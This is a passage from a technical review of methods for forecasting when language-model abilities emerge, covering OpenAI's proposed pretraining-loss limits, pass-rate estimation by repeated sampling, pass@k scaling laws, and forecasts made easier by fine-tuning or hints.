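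| about 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | 37% |
| about 0.91 | GPT-4 | 40% |
| about 0.76 | a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 47% |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | further "transformative" abilities expected | 50% to 51% |

The forecast in the last row doesn't specify any abilities. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as writing, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". He added that OpenAI might not yet be testing for them. The range comes from extrapolating recent progress, so it is a forecast that something important will happen at about that loss. A safety team would need to know which abilities to expect in order to decide which safeguards to build.

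The value of 0.76 is also not a measured threshold in Du's sense. Du and colleagues compared models of several sizes on the same tests, before any further training. OpenAI's value describes one developer's models, which differed in their later training as well as in their loss. To show that the loss was decisive, OpenAI would have to give models on both sides of 0.76 the same later training and the same chance to work on open problems.

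Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, responded that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would fall where on OpenAI's loss axis (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). It is hard to prove that no such prediction exists, but Pachocki's own uncertainty about the next range supports Yudkowsky's point. Loss still has some predictive value. Forecasters have used it to predict average scores, and scores on tests where models already do better than chance, but they have lacked a correct forecast of the loss at which a new ability would appear.

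OpenAI's curve also shows that loss plotted against time can surprise forecasters. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of METR, which evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the data on 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. From 0.76, the loss would reach 0.68 to 0.70 in about five to six months on the faster trend and in about three years on the slower one.

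This acceleration is consistent with the scaling laws, which relate loss to compute and data for a fixed recipe. A developer can move along the same curve faster by spending more, or move to a better curve by changing the recipe. OpenAI's graph doesn't separate the two because it shows dates rather than compute. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) said he would like to see the same graph with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

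Some of the change may come from the measurement itself. Mowshowitz reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape could be an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. He also notes that OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that it admits having little held-out text. Ord also objects that recent models train with more emphasis on code, so their loss on code could fall faster than their loss on other text.

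### Similar loss, different abilities

The losses also don't reflect most of the progress OpenAI made between 2023 and late 2025. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, despite coming out almost three years later. He concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5, which was simply larger, OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from models that reason before answering.

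Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, made this argument with numbers. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't register the effects of reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards the model for successful outputs. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces his figures, which combine OpenAI's published losses with Anthropic's index of overall capability:

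| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but differ by 15.5 points. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) attributes the gap to post-training. Ranking the four models by loss would put GPT-4.5 first, but it comes third on the index. According to oaoage, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

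These figures show that a finished model's loss isn't enough to predict its abilities, even when the developer knows the loss exactly. They don't contradict Du's experiments, which tested models straight after pretraining. A model may also solve many more problems by reasoning at length while its loss stays the same, since OpenAI says, as overfeed.news reports, that writing out a chain of thought doesn't reduce a model's perplexity.

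Two models with the same loss are only an example, so it would help to know how quickly abilities grow at constant loss in general. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated this from 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Their weights are public, so he could measure the loss of each underlying pretrained model himself. He used web text, code and other material published after the models' training data ended, and adjusted for differences between tokenizers. He then fitted

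capability = a − b·L + c·t

where L is the loss, t is the release date of the finished model, and a, b and c are fitted constants. Capability is a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale built from many benchmarks.

The fit explained 90% of the variation. At constant loss, capability rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models of the period improved by 13.3 points a year, so growth at constant loss was 52% as fast (interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov got almost the same result whether he measured loss on code or on web text, which weakens Ord's objection about code, at least for these models.

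The estimate doesn't show how much of the growth came from reinforcement learning, because release date stands in for everything that improved apart from loss, including instruction data and longer reasoning. The sample is small, and Ivanov warns that the result may not carry over to the leading companies' closed models. Still, loss and date together predicted overall capability well across developers who used different training data. Keeping the data the same may therefore matter less for predicting a broad index than for predicting a single ability, since strengths and weaknesses on individual tests partly cancel out.

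### What a limit on loss would assume

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor their models better. Developers could set such a limit without knowing which abilities lie beyond it. But unless they know the thresholds, they can't tell whether a limit of 0.70 would come just before a dangerous ability or long after it.

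A limit on loss would also fail to hold abilities constant. Ivanov calculates that, if his result applies to the leading companies, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. He is unsure whether the past rate would continue if developers could improve models only through later training and longer reasoning. The Rupture Brief reports Kaplan's warning that developers would respond by scaling up reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. If they did, abilities would grow faster under a limit than Ivanov's estimate of growth at constant loss, which he measured without a limit in place.

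Developers could also change the number without changing the model's abilities. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite on any test text containing a Z, but it could otherwise be highly capable. Tokenizers cause a more common problem. If two models each have a total loss of 100 on a passage, but one's tokenizer splits it into 100 tokens and the other's into 130, their losses per token are 1.00 and 0.77. That difference is as large as the one between GPT-3.5 and the model that began producing new mathematics. Davidmanheim raises this objection about Anthropic, whose models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, and reports that several defenders of the proposal said the tokenizer difference would be easy to correct for.

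For now, each company measures loss on its own code. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's caution that only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared, not their heights. Anthropic therefore can't look up a loss of 0.76 on its own curve to find when its models should have started producing new mathematics.

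## Measuring success rates close to zero by repeated attempts

A forecaster who uses task loss or pretraining loss has to convert it back into a test score. Another approach keeps the real task and marking rule but gives each model far more attempts. Language models usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so repeated attempts at one problem can give different answers. The pass rate is the probability that one attempt succeeds. A model with a pass rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 99% chance of failing 100 attempts in a row, so after 100 attempts it is hard to distinguish from a model that can't solve the problem at all. Over 30,000 attempts, it has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

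### Sampling until the model succeeds

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) call their version of this method PassUntil in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. The tester samples answers to a problem and checks each one until r are correct. If that takes K attempts, the estimated pass rate is r/K. If the true pass rate is p, the test takes about r/p attempts on average, and the typical relative error is about 1/√r.

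| True pass rate | 1 success (error 100%) | 2 successes (71%) | 25 successes (20%) | 100 successes (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−2 | 100 | 200 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| 10^−4 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 250,000 | 1 million |
| 10^−6 | 1 million | 2 million | 25 million | 100 million |

Hu and colleagues sampled answers to each problem until r were correct, with r set to 1 or 2, and gave up after 10,000 or 100,000 attempts, depending on the test. Even with the higher limit, a pass rate of 10^−6 would be measured as zero about 90% of the time. The estimated pass rate is r/K, where K is the number of attempts. When r is small, this estimate is too high on average, because an early success gives a very large value. If the true rate is 1% and the tester stops at the first success, the average estimate is 4.7%. The formula (r − 1)/(K − 1) removes this bias but needs at least two successes.

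Repeated attempts can take an amount of compute comparable to training. HumanEval has 164 problems. Suppose each program takes 200 tokens and the model has 1.5 billion parameters, like the second-largest one that Hu's group trained. Finding two successes per problem at a pass rate of 10^−6 would take about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, or 70% of the compute used to train the model. At a pass rate of 10^−4, it would take less than 1%.

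Calculating the pass rate from the model's probabilities would take much less computation than sampling, but Hu and colleagues explain that this generally doesn't work because a problem can have many correct solutions, and a model can produce the same solution through different sequences of tokens. For example, it can write "123" as one token or as three. The probability of one reference answer therefore leaves out other ways of succeeding that would count when sampling.

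### From tiny pass rates to a forecast

To extrapolate, Hu and colleagues use the formula

pass rate ≈ e^(−c·N^(−α))

where N is the number of parameters and c and α are fitted constants. They derive it much as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo derived p^L, by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. They also assume that the loss on every token falls towards zero as a power law with the same exponent. If the formula holds, plotting ln(−ln(pass rate)) against ln N gives a straight line.

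The formula depends on the logarithm of the pass rate, so even a rough estimate of the rate is useful. If an estimate of 10^−5 is wrong by a factor of two, −ln p is off by only 0.7 from a value of about 11.5. But a long extrapolation magnifies the error. Suppose one model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts, and a model ten times as large solves it once in 10,000. The formula then predicts a pass rate of 0.9% for a model a thousand times as large as the second. If the two estimates were off by a factor of two in opposite directions, the forecast could be from 0.05% to 5.5%. Sampling until each model had 100 successes would narrow the range to about 0.65% to 1.2%, but would take around 11 million attempts.

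Hu and colleagues tested the formula on two series of models, one trained on code and the other on code and general text. Each series had seven sizes, from 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters. They fitted the formula to the six smaller models and predicted the largest model's performance. Besides HumanEval, they used two BIG-bench tasks, which were guessing a film from emojis and reasoning about dates.

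They first fitted one curve to each test's average, but problems in the same test can improve at very different scales. These are the pass rates on two HumanEval problems:

| Parameters | 0.03B | 0.1B | 0.2B | 0.5B | 0.9B | 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier problem | 0.4% | 5% | 35% | 36% | 57% | 80% |
| Harder problem | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.06% | 0.19% | 0.81% |

The easier problem accounts for most of the average but has little room to improve, so future gains must come increasingly from problems like the harder one. Hu and colleagues therefore also fitted a separate curve to each problem and averaged the forecasts. For problems with too few successes, they predicted the loss on the reference answer and converted it to a pass rate using the relationship measured on easier problems. Their most accurate forecasts combined repeated sampling with this proxy.

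| Test (model series) | Actual pass rate | One curve for the test | One curve per problem | Error of the latter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval (code and text) | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% | 2.9% |
| Dates (code and text) | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% | 1.7% |
| Emoji films (code and text) | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% | 19% |

The last column gives the error relative to the actual pass rate. The 0.05% error became the paper's headline result, but luck probably contributed, since the same method was off by 2.9% on the same test with the other series. The extrapolation was also short, as the largest model used only about 2.5 times as much compute as the next largest. Its pass rates were still 6% or lower. The experiment shows that sampling can reveal a trend in scores too low for an ordinary test to detect, but it doesn't show that the trend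 continues as scores become high.

### Tasks that improved faster than the formula

The formula failed on eight BIG-bench tasks that ask a model to pick up an unusual pattern from examples, such as writing dates in a strange format. On five, the pass rate rose faster and faster relative to the formula as the models grew, a pattern Hu and colleagues call accelerated emergence. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts. Each task had only 20 questions.

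A common explanation for sudden improvement is that a task requires several steps. Hu and colleagues prove that if the success rate of each step follows their formula, the success rate of the whole task grows no faster than the formula predicts, because the hardest step eventually limits it. They suggest instead that a network may contain several "circuits", or ways of solving the task, and that a better one takes over at larger scale. In the following invented example, a model has two circuits that each follow the formula, and it performs as well as the better one.

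| Model size | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit A | 0.005% | 0.03% | 0.17% | 0.6% |
| Circuit B | practically 0 | 0.00001% | 0.17% | 7.7% |
| Observed pass rate | 0.005% | 0.03% | 0.17% | 7.7% |

A forecaster who fitted a curve to the pass rates of the first three models would predict 0.6% for the fourth, about a thirteenth of the true value. More attempts wouldn't improve the forecast, because the first three models' observed pass rates already match circuit A exactly.

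The evidence for the circuits is thin. A curve with two circuits fitted the results better, but it has more adjustable constants, and Hu and colleagues call their check superficial. They fitted these tasks after seeing the results rather than trying to forecast them.

### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

The best-known forecast from pass rates is now history. In 2023, OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's pass rates on part of HumanEval from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It registered the predictions before training finished. The formula was

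−average of ln(pass rate) = α·C^(−k)

where C is training compute, α and k are positive constants, and the average runs over a group of problems. After leaving out the 15 hardest problems, OpenAI sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It published the curve for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. According to the report, the other groups came out almost as well, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

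OpenAI required every small model to have solved each problem at least once because it averaged the logarithms of the pass rates, and a single estimated pass rate of zero would make that average infinite. The average of the logarithms doesn't determine the test score, as in the earlier example of easy and hard questions.

OpenAI hypothesised that the relationship held for all the problems, but said that very low pass rates are difficult or impossible to estimate. It also said that performance on a single problem can get worse with scale, and that some abilities, such as the one Hindsight Neglect tests, remained hard to predict. It did not publish GPT-4's size or training compute, so outsiders can't repeat the forecast.

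### At least one success in k attempts

Instead of estimating a tiny pass rate, testers can report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a problem with pass rate p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the score on a test is the average over its problems. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew up to 10,000 answers per problem and found large gains even for weak models. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, Google's Gemma-2B rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. On competition mathematics, a Pythia model with 160 million parameters rose from 0.27% to 57%. However, all eight Pythia models scored zero on CodeContests even with 10,000 attempts, so repeated sampling can leave a whole model family in the flat region.

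For most models and tests, the curves roughly followed a power law:

−ln(pass@k) ≈ a·k^(−b)

This is surprising, because the chance of failing all k attempts on any one problem is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed that individual problems behave this way and showed that the power law comes from the spread of pass rates across problems. For example, a model might solve 1% of problems with one attempt on each of two tests. Every problem on test A has a pass rate of 1%, while on test B most pass rates are lower and a few are much higher.

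| Attempts per problem | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolved on test A | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 0% |
| Unsolved on test B | 99% | 91% | 57% | 22% | 7% |

After k attempts, the unsolved problems are mainly those with pass rates below about 1/k. Test B always has some of these left, and eventually each tenfold increase in attempts divides their number by about 3.2. More generally, Schaeffer and colleagues prove that pass@k follows a power law with exponent b if, and under mild conditions only if, the density of pass rates p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1). Test B has b = 0.5, which gives the factor of 10^0.5 ≈ 3.2.

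The spread also means that pass@k and the ordinary score can rank models differently. Suppose one model always solves 1% of the problems and never solves the rest, while a second solves every problem 0.5% of the time. The first scores 1% with either one attempt or 1,000, while the second rises from 0.5% to 99.3%. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that for seven weak models on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, the correlation between the rankings by average score and by pass@k fell from 0.62 at five attempts to 0.05 at 50. On problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition, the two rankings agreed throughout that range.

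### Extrapolating pass@k to larger models

With enough attempts, a model that scores near zero can have a pass@k well above zero, which gives the forecaster a curve to fit. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested how far ahead such a curve can predict. They used checkpoints from eight sizes of Pythia, covering about five orders of magnitude in compute, on 128 problems each from GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. For each k, they fitted

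−ln(pass@k) = E₀ + C₀/C^α

where C is training compute and E₀, C₀ and α depend on k. On GSM8K, the fitted E₀ was about 2 for a single attempt, which would cap the score at roughly 14% however much compute a developer used. By k = 100 this term had fallen almost to zero, and the curve became steeper as k increased.

However, making more attempts did not extend the range of the forecasts. To predict the largest model's GSM8K result reliably, Schaeffer and colleagues needed models within a factor of about 100 of its compute for one or 100 attempts, and within a factor of about 30 for 10,000 attempts. They obtained more stable constants by replacing compute with the probability of a reference solution, but that formula predicted only about as accurately as the other formulas. To use it, a forecaster would first have to predict that probability for the larger model.

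*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* combines compute and attempts in one formula for HumanEval:

ln(−ln(pass@k)) = ln A + α·ln C + β·ln k + δ·ln C·ln k

The formula's last term allows extra attempts to help a larger model more than a smaller one. The Apple team fitted the formula to runs below 6 × 10^21 FLOP with at most 32 attempts. Its average error was 2.8 percentage points on held-out results with more compute or more attempts. Each study used a single architecture or model family, so neither shows that the constants would hold for another training recipe.

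### Cheaper estimates

If the spread of pass rates determines pass@k, a tester can estimate that spread from a modest sample and calculate pass@k for many more attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues did this by fitting a distribution to the observed successes. A problem with no successes is still informative, because its pass rate is probably below one divided by the number of attempts. In simulations with a known true exponent, this method needed 100 to 10,000 times fewer samples than fitting a straight line to pass@k on logarithmic axes.

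*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) explains why the straight-line method does badly. The method treats the values of pass@k for different k as independent measurements, although they come from the same answers. It also ignores that some values are noisier than others. The power law may hold only for values of k too large for the tester's budget. On real data, the method sometimes predicted pass rates above 100%.

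Their alternative assumes that the pass rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fits it directly to the number of successes and attempts on each problem. The method makes each new attempt on the problem with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties by choosing the one with the fewest attempts. Easy problems matter little when k is large, because the model will almost certainly solve them within k attempts. According to a formula in the paper, a tester estimating pass@1,000 should make the most attempts on problems with pass rates around 1 in 2,000.

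Kazdan and colleagues tested this on programming problems, mathematics problems and harmful requests, for which they had 10,000 recorded attempts each. Their method came closest to the true values of pass@k for k between 10 and 1,000. They could not easily tell how much of the benefit came from choosing problems adaptively and how much from the better fit. An impossible problem, such as one with a wrong answer key, would also eventually use up all the remaining attempts.

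Even with these savings, the rarest successes are hard to detect. Kazdan and colleagues had 10,000 attempts per problem, so they could not check pass rates below about 10^−4. If a model fails every attempt at every problem, the data are consistent with pass rates of either 10^−6 or zero, and any forecast depends on the assumed distribution of pass rates.

### Lucky guesses

Repeated attempts are much less useful on multiple-choice tests. A model that guesses among four options has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts. Lucky guesses also hide small gains, so distinguishing a success rate of 25.1% from 25% takes about 1.5 million attempts. The tester can avoid sampling by reading the probability the model assigns to each option, but a slight excess over 25% might only reflect a preference for a particular letter. Hu and colleagues restrict their method to tasks where guessing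 scores zero, and leave other tasks to future research.

A model that has to write out its answer can still guess correctly, and at very low pass rates lucky guesses can account for most of the successes. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a model that picks one at random is right on average once in 1,000 attempts and almost certainly succeeds at least once in 10,000. A high pass@10,000 on such problems is therefore not evidence of mathematical ability. The same concern applies to the small Pythia model's 57% on competition mathematics.

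Hu and colleagues removed 9 of the 50 emoji questions because the film titles were common words, such as "It", which a model could easily write by accident. Larger models did no better than smaller ones on those questions. The researchers also removed three date questions that a model could answer by copying a date from the text.

Brown and colleagues checked the reasoning behind 105 correct answers to GSM8K problems from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The reasoning was valid in 96 cases, including 11 of the 15 from problems with a pass rate of 10% or less. Three of the other four came from a problem whose answer key was wrong. This is reassuring for a fairly capable model, but it doesn't show whether the rare correct answers of much weaker models also come from valid reasoning.

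Programs are easier to check automatically, but the tests can be wrong too. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same solution. With hundreds of attempts, a model has more chances to pass such a test by luck. Leaving those problems out made little difference to their overall results. They also checked 122 problems in CodeContests and found that the tests for 35 of them rejected at least one solution listed as correct.

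### Long agent tasks

An attempt at a grade-school problem costs a fraction of a cent, but an AI agent may work for hours on a task. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt at a simulated cyberattack designed by the UK AI Security Institute costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a leading model. At that price, getting two successes would cost $600,000 to $1 million on average if the pass rate is 1%, and $60 million to $100 million if it is 0.01%. Ten failed attempts would cost up to $50,000 and still be consistent with a pass rate of 26%.

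Evaluators can use fewer and shorter attempts by dividing the task into milestones and starting the agent from a prepared state before each one. Suppose a task has four milestones and the agent passes each 10% of the time, so it completes the whole task once in 10,000 attempts on average. Getting eight successes at every milestone takes about 320 short attempts and gives roughly the same accuracy as two complete successes, which would take about 20,000 full attempts.

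Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, analyse what a tester can conclude if the agent fails every such attempt. The answer depends on what the agent loses when it fails. If p is the small chance of passing each of k milestones and B is the number of attempts the agent can make, counting each try at a milestone, its chance of finishing is approximately

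- B·p^k if every failure sends it back to the start
- (B·p)^k/k! if it keeps all its progress

Suppose a task has four milestones, and a tester who has recorded ten failures at each one wants 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task. Those 40 failures are enough for up to 169 attempts if the agent has to start over each time, but for only ten if it keeps its progress. An agent that can save its work is therefore much harder to certify as safe.

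The calculation also assumes that the agent is no more likely to pass a milestone during a real task than from the prepared state. This could be false if, for example, the agent learned something useful earlier in the task. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the milestone tests don't check this assumption.

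## Making the test easier with fine-tuning or hints

A forecaster can make almost any test easier by fine-tuning the models on the task or showing them part of the solution. With enough help, small models score above chance and their scores show a trend. The forecaster measures how the score depends on model scale and the amount of help, then extrapolates to a larger model with no help.

### Fine-tuning on the task

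In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) plotted test scores against pretraining loss for checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of Meta's LLaMA, at 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. With ordinary few-shot prompts, scores stayed flat as loss fell, then rose. After fine-tuning on the task, the curve had the same shape, but the rise began at a higher loss, and so in weaker models. With more fine-tuning data, it began at a still higher loss. For this training recipe, at least, checkpoints of different sizes with the same loss also scored about the same after fine-tuning.

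They describe each curve with two straight pieces:

score = B + A·max(E − L, 0)

Here L is the pretraining loss, B the score in the flat region, A the slope of the rise, and E the loss at which the rise begins, which they call the point of emergence. When the fine-tuning set has D examples, the point of emergence follows

E(D) = k·(log D)^α + C

where k, α and C are constants. Snell and colleagues fit all the constants together, using every combination of checkpoint and amount of data. They then set D to the number of worked examples in the prompt, which is five on MMLU, to predict where the score will rise without fine-tuning. With invented constants (k = 0.01, α = 2, C = 1.8 and natural logarithms), the law gives:

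| Examples | 10,000 | 1,000 | 300 | 5, in the prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss at which the score starts to rise | 2.65 | 2.28 | 2.13 | 1.83 |

A forecaster whose best model has a loss of 2.0 can observe the first three values but has to extrapolate the last. The smallest fine-tuning sets that still produce a rise, often a few hundred examples, are usually the most informative because they are closest to the target.

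Treating five examples in a prompt like five examples of fine-tuning is only a convention. The forecasts changed little when Snell and colleagues set D to one, or to twice the number of examples in the prompt. On MMLU, removing the examples from the prompt did not move the point of emergence, and neither did optimising a special prefix for the prompt. LoRA, which makes a very small change to the model's own parameters, moved it about as far as full fine-tuning. Snell and colleagues do not know whether fine-tuning brings out an ability the model already has or speeds up a change that more pretraining would have caused.

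### Tests on four benchmarks

To test the method, Snell and colleagues fitted the law only to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model, which scored at or near chance without fine-tuning. They used the two larger models to find where the scores actually rose. They included three familiar benchmarks and CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical. The last column shows how far ahead, in training compute, the method could predict the rise.

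| Test | Predicted loss | 90% interval | Actual loss | Lead in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.86 | 1.83 to 1.87 | 1.81 | × 4.3 |
| GSM8K | 2.01 | 1.81 to 2.00 | 1.98 | × 3.9 |
| CoLA | 1.77 | 1.71 to 1.80 | 1.83 | × 2.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.83 | 1.78 to 1.84 | 1.83 | × 1.9 |

All four predictions were within 0.1 of the actual loss, which was the criterion for success, but the actual value fell outside two of the four intervals. On CoLA, the ability appeared in weaker models than the interval covered, which is more dangerous for a safety team than an ability appearing later than predicted.

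The forecasts also depended on details that a forecaster could not check in advance. Snell and colleagues drew two random samples of training questions at each size to average out noise. When they used only one, the error on CommonsenseQA was either 0.04 or 1.56, depending on which sample they kept. On the same test, leaving out the last of the nine checkpoints raised the error from 0.003 to 0.99. On GSM8K, as they removed later checkpoints one by one, the forecast succeeded, then failed, then succeeded again. The lead of 3.9 is based on the earliest success.

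The method needs many training runs, though each is short. For MMLU, fine-tuning each of six checkpoints on thirteen sets takes 78 runs. MMLU has no training set, so the researchers fine-tuned on its test questions and measured scores on its separate validation questions.

Extrapolating to two to four times the compute is a short reach compared with the thousandfold extrapolation that OpenAI reported for GPT-4's programming scores. But OpenAI's small models had already solved the problems it forecast, while the models here had scored at or near chance.

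### Comparing training data and forecasting a harder test

Snell and colleagues then tried two practical uses. The first was to judge a pretraining dataset before any model trained on it leaves the flat region. OpenLLaMA has a second version, trained on a different mixture of web text and code. Using only 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, they predicted that MMLU scores would start to rise at a loss of 2.31 for the second version and 2.25 for the first, measured on the same web text. The actual values were 2.32 and 2.23, so they correctly predicted that the second version would improve earlier. However, the two versions also use different tokenizers, which can change the loss per token. An earlier rise also doesn't guarantee a better score at larger scale, although the second version did score better here.

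The second use was a forecast for APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. Meta's LLaMA 2 models solved almost none of them: 0.04% with 7 or 13 billion parameters and 0.16% with 70 billion. After fine-tuning all three on different amounts of APPS data, Snell and colleagues predicted that scores would start to rise at a loss of 1.36. The largest model had a loss of 1.50. They estimated that a model would need about 325 billion parameters to reach 1.36, with an interval of 250 to 500 billion. A second way of estimating the uncertainty gave 225 to 830 billion.

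Nobody can check this forecast, because it applies to a larger LLaMA 2 trained on the same data, and Meta never released one. The researchers also converted loss to model size using a curve through only four losses, which they read off a graph. Near the forecast, a difference of 0.1 in loss on that curve corresponds to roughly a threefold difference in model size. An error small enough to count as a success in the earlier tests could therefore be about as large as the whole lead in compute.

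Snell and colleagues say that fine-tuning may be less effective in settings such as agent tasks, where a model may have to combine many skills, and that this needs further testing.

### Three kinds of hint

Hints don't change the model's parameters. Van Adrichem and colleagues define a hint level H for each test, where H = 0 is the original test and higher values make it easier. They use three kinds of hint.

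- Truncation puts the first part of a worked solution in the prompt. At H = 0.25, the model sees the first 10 words of a 40-word solution.
- Masking shows words from the whole solution but hides most of them. At H = 0.25, the model sees about 10 of the 40 words, scattered at random.
- Logit mixing lets a stronger model, the teacher, influence each token as the weaker model writes its answer.

The worked solutions leave out the final answer so that the model can't copy it. GSM8K includes solutions. For AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, the researchers had leading models solve the problems, kept the solutions that reached the right answer, and had a model rewrite them without that answer.

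In logit mixing, the score of each possible next token is

s = z_model + H·z_teacher

where z is a logit, the score that a model gives a token before it converts the scores into probabilities. Adding logits amounts to multiplying probabilities. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and the weaker model gives the right one a probability of 10% while the teacher gives it 95%. The mixture then chooses it 33% of the time at H = 0.5, 68% at H = 1 and 98% at H = 2. As H increases further, the output becomes entirely the teacher's.

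For the Delphi ladder, the teacher was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the worked solution in its prompt. Logit mixing suits very weak models, which may be unable to use a written solution. With truncation, Delphi models trained with less than 10^22 FLOP scored at most 12% on GSM8K, even when they saw all of the solution except the final answer. Masking raised their scores more than truncation did. At H = 0.5, every model trained with at least 9 × 10^18 FLOP scored above 7%, whereas without hints scores stay at the floor until 10^22 FLOP.

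### Trading help for scale

Van Adrichem and colleagues found that a higher hint level affects scores in much the same way as a larger model. They therefore extended the floored sigmoid with a term for the hint:

accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L)·σ(β₁·C + β₂·H + β₃))

As before, C is the base-10 logarithm of training compute (or of the number of parameters), F is the score in the flat region, and A is the ceiling. L is the lower end of the S-curve, not a loss. β₁ sets how much a larger scale helps, β₂ sets how much a stronger hint helps, and β₃ shifts the curve along the scale axis.

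Above the floor, two models have the same accuracy whenever β₁·C + β₂·H is the same for both. With C on the horizontal axis and H on the vertical axis, points of equal accuracy lie on straight lines with slope −β₁/β₂. A tenfold increase in compute therefore has the same effect on accuracy as raising the hint level by β₁/β₂. In the following invented example, the curve runs from 0 to 100%, β₁ is 1.5 and β₂ is 6, so a tenfold increase in compute is equivalent to raising the hint level by 0.25.

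| Compute (FLOP) | H = 0 | H = 0.25 | H = 0.5 | H = 0.75 | H = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7% | 26% |
| 10^20 | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7% | 26% | 61% |
| 10^21 | 1.7% | 7% | 26% | 61% | 88% |
| 10^23 | 26% | 61% | 88% | 97% | 99% |

The forecaster trains only the first three models. Their scores without hints are too low to measure well, but the forecaster can estimate both slopes from the columns on the right. The 10^19 model at H = 1 scores the same as the 10^21 model at H = 0.5, so a hundredfold increase in compute has the same effect on the score as half a unit of hint level. If the pattern continues, another hundredfold increase will make up for removing the remaining half unit, and the 10^23 model will score 26% with no hint.

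The forecast assumes that this exchange rate is the same at all scales and hint levels. Real scores roughly followed this pattern. When van Adrichem and colleagues fitted the formula to whole model families, its average error was about 3 percentage points for masking and truncation, and 1.7 for logit mixing on Delphi. With masking on Delphi, the exchange rate changed near the floor, where small models score.

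### Forecasts with and without hints

For each forecast, van Adrichem and colleagues fitted the formula to the scores of the smallest models in a family at every hint level, then set H to zero to predict the largest model's score. They compared this prediction with one from an ordinary S-curve from 0 to 100%, fitted to the same small models' scores without hints.

| Forecast | Error with hints | Error of the ordinary S-curve |
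|---|---|---|
| Delphi at 10^23 FLOP on GSM8K, from models up to 10^20 FLOP | under 3 points | 13 points |
| Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters on AIME, from the two smallest models | 3.0 points | 88.2 points |
| Median over all families and tests | 4.3 points | 21 points |

The Delphi forecast used logit mixing, and the largest model in the fit had a thousandth of the target model's compute. The target scored 25.9%. Even when the fit included models up to 10^22 FLOP, the ordinary curve was 12 points too low. A two-step forecast, which predicts the loss on worked solutions and then the score from that loss, gave nearly zero when the researchers fitted both steps to the small models, which gave no usable points for the second step.

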